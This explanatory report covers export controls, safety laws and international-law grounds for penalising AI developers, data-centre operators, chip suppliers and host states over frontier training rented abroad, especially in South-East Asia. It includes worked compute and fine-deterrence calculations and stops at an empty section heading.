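# Penalties on AI developers and on states hosting frontier AI training for third parties

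## What is frontier training for third parties, and who can be penalised for it?

Frontier training means training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with close to the most computing power anyone has used so far. Training for third parties is done in a data centre for a customer that does not own the data centre and is based in another country. The usual example is a Chinese company that rents American-designed chips in Malaysia or Thailand, trains a model on them and keeps the model.

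Governments can penalise frontier training for third parties by fining the company that trains the model (the developer), cutting off chips to the company that runs the data centre and rents out its computing power (the operator), punishing the seller of the chips, or restricting trade with the country where the data centre is located (the host state). The United States is the most active government, mainly through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls. Since 19 November 2026, the BIS Remote Access Rule has required a licence when data centres abroad supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The same penalties could be used to enforce an international limit on frontier training, but no such limit is in force.

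### What a training run needs, and how to measure it

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, its parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. This takes chips, electricity, data and staff. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), commonly eight to a server, wired together so that thousands can work on one model. A server with eight H100s, a widely used chip from the American designer Nvidia, draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so 300 such servers need about 3 megawatts before cooling. The staff write the code, watch the run and restart it when hardware fails, nearly all of which they can do from another country. Governments that want to stop a run abroad target the hardware largely because chips and power lines stay in place, while engineers and data files (text, images or video) can move.

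Engineers count the size of a run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. For language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only that part counts.)

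BIS rates chips by a different measure, total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review (2026) describes it as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the bit length of the numbers:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

The formula includes a 2 because each multiply-accumulate is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. On 16-bit numbers the chip runs half as fast, but each operation counts for twice as much, so the rating is the same. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their ratings. The Remote Access Rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to 758 H100s, or to 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, according to National Law Review.

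TPP measures how fast a cluster could train a model, whereas FLOP counts the total operations performed. A regulator can't tell from a cluster's TPP how long the customer ran it, or whether they trained anything at all.

### One rented run, from start to finish

In early March 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Huang and Lin (2025) reported in *Chinese AI firms ship hard drives abroad to dodge chip curbs* that the drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips, and that the engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives a total of 4.8 petabytes because it assumes each drive held 80 terabytes. Huang and Lin's wording gives 80 terabytes as the total for all 60 drives, and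 no single hard disk on sale in 2025 held that much.

The chain begins with the sale of the servers. US law governs that sale even when both buyer and seller are outside America, because BIS claims authority over the export and re-export of chips based on US technology. Its restrictions in early 2025 depended on where the chips were going and where the buyer was headquartered. A Malaysian buyer installing them in Malaysia passed both tests, provided it was not buying for a Chinese company.

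The Chinese company then leases time on the machines, which the lessor still owns, and the operator supplies power, cooling and repairs. Malaysia has jurisdiction over the building, the operator and the contract. When the story broke, the Malaysian trade ministry replied that servers with AI chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used to* (2025). The ministry added that circumventing export controls was illegal and that it would help other governments monitor trade in goods they control. Beijing said that it told Chinese firms to obey local law and that it opposed coercing other countries into restricting their cooperation with China.

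The data, which belong to the developer, arrive next on drives. US chip controls do not cover the data, but China could regulate the export of the drives and Malaysia could regulate their import.

During training, the operator keeps the machines running while the customer's engineers decide what the machines compute. If each server held eight H100-class chips (Huang and Lin do not name the chip), the cluster had 2,400 chips and about 38 million TPP, more than three times the threshold BIS set a year and a half later. Running for 90 days at 40% of peak speed, it would have performed about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Outside estimates of the training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. So the best-documented case of training on rented machines was probably not frontier training, even by the standard of two years earlier.

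Lawyers disagree about whether the United States had any jurisdiction at this stage. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*, an explainer from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, states that such rentals were not illegal before 16 November 2026. BIS now maintains that an October 2023 rule already covered them. Some rentals were risky under any interpretation. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, published in August 2026 by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, lists rentals by companies already on a US blacklist and rentals that hid the real customer behind a shell company or false papers.

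In the last step, the developer takes the model home, though Huang and Lin report this only as the engineers' plan. Moving the model would have been easy, because 100 billion parameters stored at two bytes each fill 200 gigabytes, a small share of one of the drives that were brought in. The US government included a control on exporting model weights (the trained parameters) in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but BIS never enforced that rule and removed the control in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. Once the files are in China, the developer is answerable for them under Chinese law, and a penalty on anyone else in the chain can only affect later training runs.

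None of this is diversion unless BIS is right about its 2023 rule. Diversion means passing controlled chips, or the use of them, to someone who is not allowed to have them. Its plainest form is smuggling, which host governments do act on. Singapore charged three men with fraud in March 2025 in cases that local media linked to Nvidia chips bound for China. Malaysia has required a permit since 14 July 2025 for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The permit does not cover training on rented chips, because the chips stay in the country.

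### Why South-East Asia

Part of Malaysia's appeal is economic. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) mentions its cheap electricity and good connections to undersea cables, and The Straits Times' *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* adds land and a professed willingness to do business with both Washington and Beijing. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, contracted data-centre capacity grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to Structure Research figures cited by 华尔街见闻.

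Export controls also contributed to Southeast Asia's data centre boom. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened restrictions on sales to China. Chinese companies began routinely training models abroad and serving users from weaker chips at home. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) finds that they dominate the region's rental market. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) reports that American companies are building in Malaysia too, so Chinese companies do not account for the whole boom.

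Some rented runs may be much larger than the March 2025 run. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that scored close to the best American models. 华尔街见闻 reports the accusation but gives no evidence beyond Kratsios's post.

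### The four targets

Penalties are meant to change the developer's conduct, but the developer is often the hardest party to reach. A company with its staff, bank accounts and customers in China has little that an American court can seize. The developer also may not be the tenant, because another firm can rent the chips and train the model on its behalf. The Remote Access Rule therefore also covers customers that train models for restricted companies (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

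An operator has a building it cannot move, needs new chips every few years, and knows or can find out who its customers are. Sometimes the operator and the developer are the same company. Alibaba Cloud, for example, runs six data centres in Malaysia, by iG's count. If Alibaba trains its own models there, that is not strictly training for a third party, but US rules on selling it the chips still apply because they depend on where a company is headquartered.

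Chip suppliers are the easiest to punish. Nvidia, for example, is an American company and faces penalties at home if it breaches export law. But suppliers don't see how their chips are used after the sale, so a government that targets them has to make them ask about their customers' customers.

The host state can license, inspect and close data centres, even though it has not rented out any computing power itself. A foreign government that cannot do these things can pressure the host instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns of consequences, including import restrictions, for countries that "tolerate evasion".

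### The kinds of measure

| Measure | What it does | Whom it can hit | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Takes money for a breach of law | Developer, operator, supplier | Assets or business in the fining state |
| Loss of market access | Bars a model or service from sale | Developer, operator | The size of the market |
| Refusal of goods | Denies chips to one company, or makes every buyer in a country apply for a licence | Developer, operator, host state | The lack of an equal product elsewhere |
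| Asset freeze | Blocks property and payments | Any named person or company | The target's need for the freezing state's banks and currency |
| Trade restriction on a country | Limits or taxes its exports | Host state | The host's dependence on that trade |

The United States refuses goods to individual companies mainly through the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign organisations that may receive US-controlled goods only under a licence. BIS usually refuses these licences. The Treasury, a different department, imposes asset freezes.

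Sanctions can also be primary or secondary. A primary sanction binds people, companies and goods already under the sanctioning state's jurisdiction. For example, the United States might forbid American cloud companies to serve a certain Chinese developer. A secondary sanction penalises a person or company in a third country for dealing with the main target. The United States might shut a Malaysian operator out of dollar banking because it served that same developer. The operator may have broken no law that applied to it, but it has to choose between doing business with the developer and keeping its access to the American economy.

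Controls on rented chips are hard to classify as either primary or secondary sanctions. On the American view they are primary, because the chip remains subject to US rules wherever it goes. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that a data centre can need permission even for chips it has already installed, if it starts using them to serve restricted companies. From Malaysia's perspective, a Malaysian company is selling a service in Malaysia to a Chinese customer, and a third government is demanding a licence for it. WilmerHale partly shares this view, and reads the rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority to services that non-Americans provide. The American argument also depends on the chips relying on US technology, and if they didn't, the US could impose only a secondary sanction.

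### Two settings for the same penalties

In the first setting, which is the law today, one state restricts a rival's developers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives national security and foreign policy as its purpose, and its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also mentions promoting American technology around the world ("super intelligence" is the US government's term since autumn 2026 for AI). Such controls depend on who the customer is and do not cap the size of anyone's training run. The state that wrote them can also relax them when it likes. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China.

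The second setting is a shared limit. States would agree to ban training runs above a certain size, or to allow them only under agreed conditions, and penalties would apply to whoever broke the agreement or helped to break it. The limit would presumably be set in FLOP per run, whatever the developer's nationality. Its purpose would be to restrict a dangerous technology for everyone, including the states that proposed the limit.

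An act can be an offence under American licensing rules but not under a shared limit on frontier training, or the reverse. If a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Johor to adapt a small language model, it has access to 15.8 million TPP, so the data centre's operator needs an American licence, even though the run would be far too small to fall under any limit on frontier training. If an American company trained the largest model in history in a neighbouring data centre, the customer's nationality would not trigger a licence requirement, but the company would be the first to face a penalty under a shared limit.

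## What grounds justify a penalty, and what has to be shown?

Governments and companies give five grounds for penalising a developer or those who help it: the model will serve an army or a weapons programme; someone evaded export controls; the developer copied a rival's model; the developer broke a safety duty or a training limit; and the model has already hurt someone. Each ground requires different evidence, and most don't require proof of an injury.

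### Military or weapons use of the model

The US government relies heavily on this ground. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) repeats the agency's argument, first made in October 2022, that China uses advanced chips to speed up military planning and logistics, run autonomous systems for tasks such as radar jamming, and design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles.

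To penalise someone under the military-intelligence controls, BIS has to connect particular chips with a particular kind of user or use. A general claim that chips help China's armed forces is not enough. The definitions in BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence* are narrow. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services, such as the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. A military-intelligence end use means developing, producing, operating or maintaining listed military goods in support of such an organisation. A company that trains a language model for shops and banks fits neither definition. If an intelligence unit later subscribes to the model, the chip seller is liable only if it knew at the time of the sale that this was intended.

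BIS defines "knowledge" more broadly than the everyday sense of the word. The definition includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen, and BIS infers that awareness when a person consciously disregards facts or avoids learning them. A seller who suspects that its customer is a front and decides not to ask may therefore have knowledge in the legal sense.

Carlson and Huneke write in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)* that this definition of knowledge has been in the export regulations since 1996 and in American foreign-bribery law since 1988. They expect export officials to prove knowledge as bribery prosecutors do, and they take as their model *United States v. Kozeny*, an appeal decided in 2011. The defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in the country where he invested, that privatisations there were especially prone to it, and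 that the press had previously accused his partner of corruption. He also put shell companies between himself and the partner. None of these facts alone shows that he knew of a bribe, but prosecutors could use them together to show that he was aware of a high probability of bribery.

For chips, the equivalent evidence is the 11 red flags listed in the BIS guidance. They include a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, a delivery address that is a law office, and an operator that cannot confirm that its users are based outside China. Most of these facts help show who the customer is and where the chips are going. They can establish a high probability that a Chinese company will use the chips, but they are little help in determining whether its model is for an intelligence bureau.

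So the strength of this ground depends on the customer. A government has good reason to act against a weapons laboratory before anyone fires a missile. With a commercial developer, the argument is only that the model could help an army, which is true of any capable general-purpose model. Defenders of the controls reply that commercial and military developers can't be reliably separated in China, because its policy of military-civil fusion draws civilian technology into the armed forces. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but it applies equally to every Chinese developer, so if it were enough on its own, a customer's nationality would satisfy the test of military use.

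### Evasion of export controls

The Remote Access Rule does use nationality, defined by where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. To prove a violation, BIS has to show that covered chips were going to, or already served, a data centre that gives such a company more than 12 million TPP, and that the accused party knew this and had no licence. The rule exempts a data centre that provides the computing power only for commercial recommender systems, such as the tools that suggest products in online shops, if the exporter reports the arrangement. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors, Rescinds AI* (2026) lists the dangers that BIS cites as reasons for the rule: faster weapons development, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and a disturbed military balance. BIS doesn't have to prove any of these dangers, or show that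 the model had a military use, to establish a violation.

This rule also makes knowledge easier to prove. WilmerHale reads it as presuming that the exporter knows of a violation if a data centre won't or can't supply enough information to check compliance. National Law Review treats the missing information as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping, which is milder because other evidence might resolve it. On both readings, the exporter bears the risk that the data centre won't supply enough information.

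People also use "evasion" for conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its November 2026 rule was meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Renting chips in Johor in early 2025 did circumvent them, but whether it was an offence depends on the older rules. BIS maintains that one of those rules already applied when a Chinese company was a data centre's main remote user, with more than half of its computing power, and has told companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Yet BIS had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access and that Congress has not passed. WilmerHale infers that the agency thought it needed a change in the law. If a Chinese company rented a tenth of a data centre in 2025 and had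 no military ties, a penalty today would punish it for using a gap that the US government had left open.

The legal case for penalizing unlicensed dealings since 19 November 2026 doesn't require proof of harm, just as a customs service needn't show that smuggled goods hurt anyone. The moral case for penalizing evasion is only as strong as the case for the underlying control, because the penalty's purpose is to protect that control.

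### Copying a rival's model through its outputs

American developers accuse others of distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a large number of questions. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in January 2025.

An accuser has to prove that the developer sent the questions, that it trained on the answers, and that doing so was unlawful. Unlawfulness can be the hardest of these to prove. Terms of service commonly forbid customers to build competing models from the outputs, but a breach of contract normally entitles the wronged company to damages and does not by itself justify a state penalty. Copyright is little help, since American law protects only works with human authors and a model wrote the answers. The case is stronger if the developer used false identities or stolen passwords, which may amount to fraud or unauthorised access. Trade-secret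 law can also cover a company that had reason to know its information was obtained improperly.

The loss here is commercial, and it can occur as soon as the copier saves itself the cost of research. The danger to the public is less certain, and arises mainly because the copy might lack the original's safeguards. This ground is also a weak basis for penalising the operator or the host state, because a developer can collect the original's answers anywhere and bring them to the data centre among its other files, which the operator ordinarily has no reason to read.

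### Breach of a safety duty or training limit

The European Union places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can fine a developer that breaches its duties intentionally or negligently. Negligence is easier to prove than knowledge because it covers a developer that should have realised what it was doing but did not.

The Commission doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt, because legislators have already decided that some conduct is risky enough to regulate, as they do with speed limits. The case for such penalties is strong if the threshold roughly corresponds to danger, and weaker if developers can build equally dangerous models below it.

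Proving that a run crossed a compute threshold requires showing how long the chips ran as well as how many there were. The 2,400-chip cluster in the Malaysian example would take about four months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so an inspector would need the operator's logs, the power records or the developer's own account to establish the duration. Anyone alleging a breach of an international limit would need the same kind of evidence.

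### Harm already done

Victims, prosecutors and injured states can seek a penalty for harm that has already happened. They have to prove the injury, the model's part in causing it, and some fault by the party they accuse.

Harm makes the case for acting more urgent, but a penalty still requires showing how the accused is connected to that harm. Suppose criminals use a Chinese model trained in Thailand to write malware that shuts down a hospital. The criminals might have managed with a different model, and the developer might not have foreseen what they would do. The Thai data center operator is further removed, since it supplied chips and electricity for a training run that ended before the model was released.

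Waiting for harm is also a poor policy for the worst dangers. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a government would want to act before anyone used it that way. The other grounds let it do so, but it would then penalise some people whose models would never have led to harm.

### The BIS policy statement of May 2025

BIS (2025) issued a short policy statement on 13 May 2025, one day after announcing that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. The statement explained how existing "catch-all" controls might apply to AI training. These controls can require a licence for almost any item under US export jurisdiction if the supplier knows that it will serve a dangerous use. BIS named three activities that may need a licence when they help train models for companies based in D:5 countries or Macau:

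- **Supplying the chips.** A company exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to someone such as a data-centre operator, knowing that the operator will use them to train models for such a customer.
- **Changing the use of installed chips.** An operator that already has the chips puts them to work for such a customer. BIS calls this an in-country transfer, because the end use or end user has changed, even if the chips never leave their racks.
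- **Support by US persons.** An American citizen, resident or company performs a contract, service or job, knowing that it may assist such training.

eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, from the US government's online code of regulations, controls a very broad range of support, including financing, transport, servicing and negotiation. An American engineer employed by a Malaysian operator might need a licence to restart a failed run if she knew that the model was for Chinese military intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* notes that the restriction also covers goods outside US export jurisdiction, so working on hardware free of American technology wouldn't exempt her.

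That "if" matters because BIS drafted the statement ambiguously. The sentence introducing the list requires knowledge that the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but the three entries mention only the training and the customer's headquarters. A reader of the entries alone would think that any Chinese customer triggers the licence requirement. The better reading applies the introductory condition to all three entries, so these controls would not require an operator to get a licence to train a Chinese retailer's model.

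Hughes Hubbard (2025), an American law firm, reads the statement more broadly. BIS declared that access to advanced chips for training "has the potential to enable" military-intelligence and weapons uses in D:5 countries, and the firm thinks this would trigger the catch-all controls. It expects BIS to base future cases on a party's awareness that such use was highly probable. But showing that a use is possible doesn't show that it is highly probable, so BIS would still need facts about the particular customer.

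The lists of countries also differ. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, counts 22 countries in Group D:5, but the military-intelligence rule names organisations from only ten. BIS would have to rely on the weapons controls for developers from many of the other D:5 countries.

The accompanying guidance advised chip sellers to look harder at data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can run roughly 8,000 H100s, or 127 million TPP. The legal test at that point was military use. Eighteen months later, in November 2026, BIS chose a threshold equivalent to about 1 megawatt, above which a site needs a licence even without a military link.

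### Listing a company that broke no rule

At the end of the policy statement, BIS warned that it might put foreign parties on the Entity List for training models that "could support" weapons or military-intelligence uses for D:5 companies, "even where no violation of the EAR [the US export regulations] occurs". This warning is broader than the licence requirement, which applies when someone knows that a model *will* serve such a use. A party might be listed for training a model that *could* serve one, even if it knew nothing about how the model would be used.

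A rule in the Federal Register (2008) already let BIS list a company because of the risk that it would act against American interests. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant* now requires BIS to have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that an organisation has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The risk may come from circumstances outside the organisation's control, such as a host government that keeps preventing American inspections. BIS can't use this section to list an American.

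A listing can reasonably be called prevention because it restricts future deliveries without imposing a fine or a prison sentence, and BIS may remove an organisation that has stopped the activity and is unlikely to resume it. The United States also has no general duty to supply foreigners with chips. A government that sees a serious risk would be foolish to keep supplying chips until it could prove an offence.

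Arnold & Porter, by contrast, describes the warning as a threat to punish parties that lacked the required knowledge or had no other connection with US export rules. Whether that is right depends on whom BIS lists. If an operator is training models for a missile designer and means to continue, cutting off its chips is preventive. But suppose another operator trained one model for a Chinese retailer, the contract has expired, and the operator has credibly promised to take no more such customers. Listing it would mostly serve to deter others and would penalize it for work that was lawful at the time, so the listing would be punishment in substance even if BIS called it a licensing decision.

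It is harder to judge whether a penalty is justified when an operator's government turns inspectors away. BIS can't check where the chips are or who uses them, but the operator may have done nothing wrong and may have no means of changing its government's mind. A broad listing is also harder to justify than one limited to AI chips. Refusing an operator more chips responds to the risk that it will train dangerous models, but refusing it accounting software as well adds to the harm and does little about that risk.

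The power is designed to be preventive, but in the May 2025 warning BIS used it to deter conduct it had not prohibited. The phrase "could support" describes almost any capable model, so an operator could not tell from the statement which Chinese customers it could safely serve, and a cautious one would have refused them all. The Remote Access Rule restricts more business but gives fairer notice in one respect, because an operator can add up the TPP and check a customer's ownership before signing a contract.

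### When is the host state itself responsible?

The American warning to countries that tolerate evasion of American rules mentions Entity List designations as well as import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA. But tolerating evasion is a criterion the United States set itself, and a country can meet it without violating international law.

The usual starting point in international law is the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state commits a wrong when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts apply many of them as customary law, which binds states generally.

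Attribution means treating someone's conduct as the state's own. A ministry's acts are the state's acts, and so are those of a private company when it exercises governmental powers or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Otherwise, private business on a state's territory is not attributable to it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set a high standard for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels, but the court did not attribute their abuses to it, because there was no proof that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses were committed. By that standard, a customer's training run is not attributable to the host state just because the state gave the data centre cheap land and tax relief, but it would be if the state had ordered a state-owned operator to carry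 out that particular run.

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to restrain private parties. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), more than 40 people had died when two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The ICJ held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. It refused to presume that Albania knew about the mines merely because it controlled the waters, but it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, since Britain could not investigate there. Albania had watched the strait closely, and experts found that its lookouts should have seen anyone laying mines. The court concluded that Albania must have known, and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships.

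In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the ICJ explained what diligence requires of a state when the danger comes from a business. Argentina had sued Uruguay over a mill that a Finnish company built on their shared river. The court said a state must have suitable rules, enforce them vigilantly, and exercise administrative control over public and private operators. Before a project goes ahead, the state must also have its environmental impact assessed if it risks significant harm across the border. Uruguay had breached its duties to inform and negotiate with Argentina before authorising the work, but Argentina failed to prove unlawful pollution, and the court awarded no compensation.

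Both cases concern physical danger, and lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends to computing. The United States told a UN process in 2021 that it had not found the state practice needed to treat due diligence as a general legal obligation. If it now accused Malaysia or Thailand of breaching that obligation, it would have to explain why it had changed its position.

Article 16 of the commission's articles covers a state that aids or assists *another state* in committing a wrong. The assisting state must know the circumstances, and the act must also be wrongful if the assisting state had committed it. The commission's commentary adds that the assisting state must intend its help to facilitate the wrong. Article 16 does not cover help to a private Chinese developer unless the developer's wrongful conduct is attributable to China.

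### One host that knew and one that did not look

Suppose a Chinese company rents 10,000 advanced chips in each of two countries. In one, the investment ministry approved the project after reading a file that named the customer and described the model. In the other, the ministry approved the building and the power line but never asked who would rent the chips.

If the model is an ordinary commercial one, neither country has committed an international wrong under current law, because no general rule of international law forbids such training. The ministry that knew may also have known that Washington objected, but an American licence requirement for companies does not create a duty for the host state.

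Suppose the file showed that a Chinese military unit wanted the model for an unlawful attack on a neighbour's power grid. A host that knew this would have a duty to stop the run or at least warn the neighbour. It might not breach that duty until the attack took place, because under Article 14 of the commission's articles a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. If the attack did occur, and the ministry had arranged special electricity supplies for the run in order to help, Article 16 could also apply. Merely permitting the run is less likely to count as aid. In 2007 the ICJ held that complicity in genocide requires positive action, whereas a state can breach a duty to prevent by doing nothing.

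A host state that never checked what its data centres were training is harder to hold responsible. A claim under Article 16 almost certainly fails if the state did not know. *Corfu Channel* allows a court to infer knowledge, but that is harder here than with minelaying, which is visible from the shore. A data centre draws much the same power whether its customer is training a model for cyberattacks or for film recommendations. A warning from another government that named the tenant and the purpose would weaken the host's claim of ignorance. *Pulp Mills* offers a better argument against the host, because it requires states to supervise operators, and a state that never asks operators about their customers can hardly claim to do that. An accuser would still have to show that the host should have foreseen a risk of significant harm. American law is stricter with companies, since it treats a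 chip seller that deliberately avoids the facts as knowing them, while a state that does the same may only have been careless under international law.

An international limit on frontier training would create the obligation that is missing today, and its wording would determine which hosts were in breach. If each member promised that no run above the limit would take place on its territory, both hosts would be in breach as soon as a run crossed the limit, whatever they knew. If members promised only to take reasonable measures, the host that knew and did nothing would be in breach. So would the host that did not look, if reasonable measures included asking operators who their customers were and how large their runs would be. A host that had not joined would owe neither duty, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Article 16 would not make that host responsible even if it knowingly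 helped a member's government exceed the limit, because the same run would not have been wrongful if the host had carried it out itself.

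## What can safety regulators do to a developer that breaks the rules?

The European Union and three American states have passed safety laws with penalties for large developers. These laws require developers to assess the dangers of their models, publish what they do about those dangers, and report accidents. None of them caps the size of a training run.

The laws apply based on where a developer offers its model, mostly regardless of where it trained the model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws cover any developer of frontier models that people in California, New York or Illinois can use. A Chinese company that trains a model in Johor and sells access to it in Paris and New York may therefore have duties in both places, but the Malaysian operator that rented out the chips has none under these laws.

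### Duties and maximum penalties

| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Penalties available from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document the model; for the most advanced models, also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | 2 August 2026 |
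| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, with 72-hour reports and a yearly outside audit from 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general | 1 January 2027 |

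The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose "systemic risk" and places heavier duties on their providers, the Act's term for companies that put models on the market. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers these providers must address, including chemical and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model.

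The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A provider can also be fined without breaching a safety duty, for example for giving the Commission misleading information, refusing it access to a model for evaluation, or ignoring a measure it requested under Article 93, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

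California's law is narrower, penalising only "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, lists four grounds for a penalty: failing to publish or send a required document, making a statement that the law forbids, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. Because developers write their own frameworks, the last ground gives them some reason to promise little.

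New York adopted the same four grounds, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. Legislators first set the maximum penalty at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A commentary in the New York Law Journal calls the reduced penalties "modest".

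Illinois copied New York's penalties but added audits. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must describe each way the developer departed from the law, and the developer must send the audit report to the attorney general within 30 days of receiving it. The other two states rely more on whistleblowers and on what developers disclose about themselves.

### When does a fine deter?

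A company that cares only about profit will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay. A penalty deters it only if

p × F > G

where F is the fine, G is what the company gains from the breach, and p is the chance that the regulator both detects the breach and collects the money.

Suppose a hypothetical developer with a turnover of $20 billion could skip some safety tests, release a model three months early and earn an extra $300 million in profit. The largest possible fine under the EU AI Act is 3% of turnover, or $600 million, so it deters the breach only if the probability of being fined is above one half. If the probability is one quarter, the expected fine is $150 million and the developer's expected gain is $150 million. To deter the breach at that probability, the European Commission would need to threaten a fine of more than $1.2 billion, or 6% of turnover, which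 is twice what the Act allows.

Under a fixed cap of $3 million, the developer would go ahead even if it were certain to pay. Even ten violations in New York would cost at most $28 million ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other nine), which is less than a tenth of the gain.

California considered a penalty closer to the size of the gain from breaking the rules. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set penalties for a first violation at up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and for later violations at up to 30%, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million.

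The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days of revenue. The Act uses the previous financial year's turnover, so if a company's revenue doubles every year, the maximum is only 1.5% of its current revenue. A developer that believes a three-month lead will win it the market could reasonably treat that fine as a cost of doing business.

The state penalties still have some use, because executives also care about lawsuits and customers, and a finding that a company broke its own safety promises could cost it far more than $1 million. The condition also assumes that somebody weighed the breach in advance. In an accident, the company may not have done so, but it still chose how much to spend on monitoring, and G is then the money it saved by spending too little.

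### What followed the incidents of 2026

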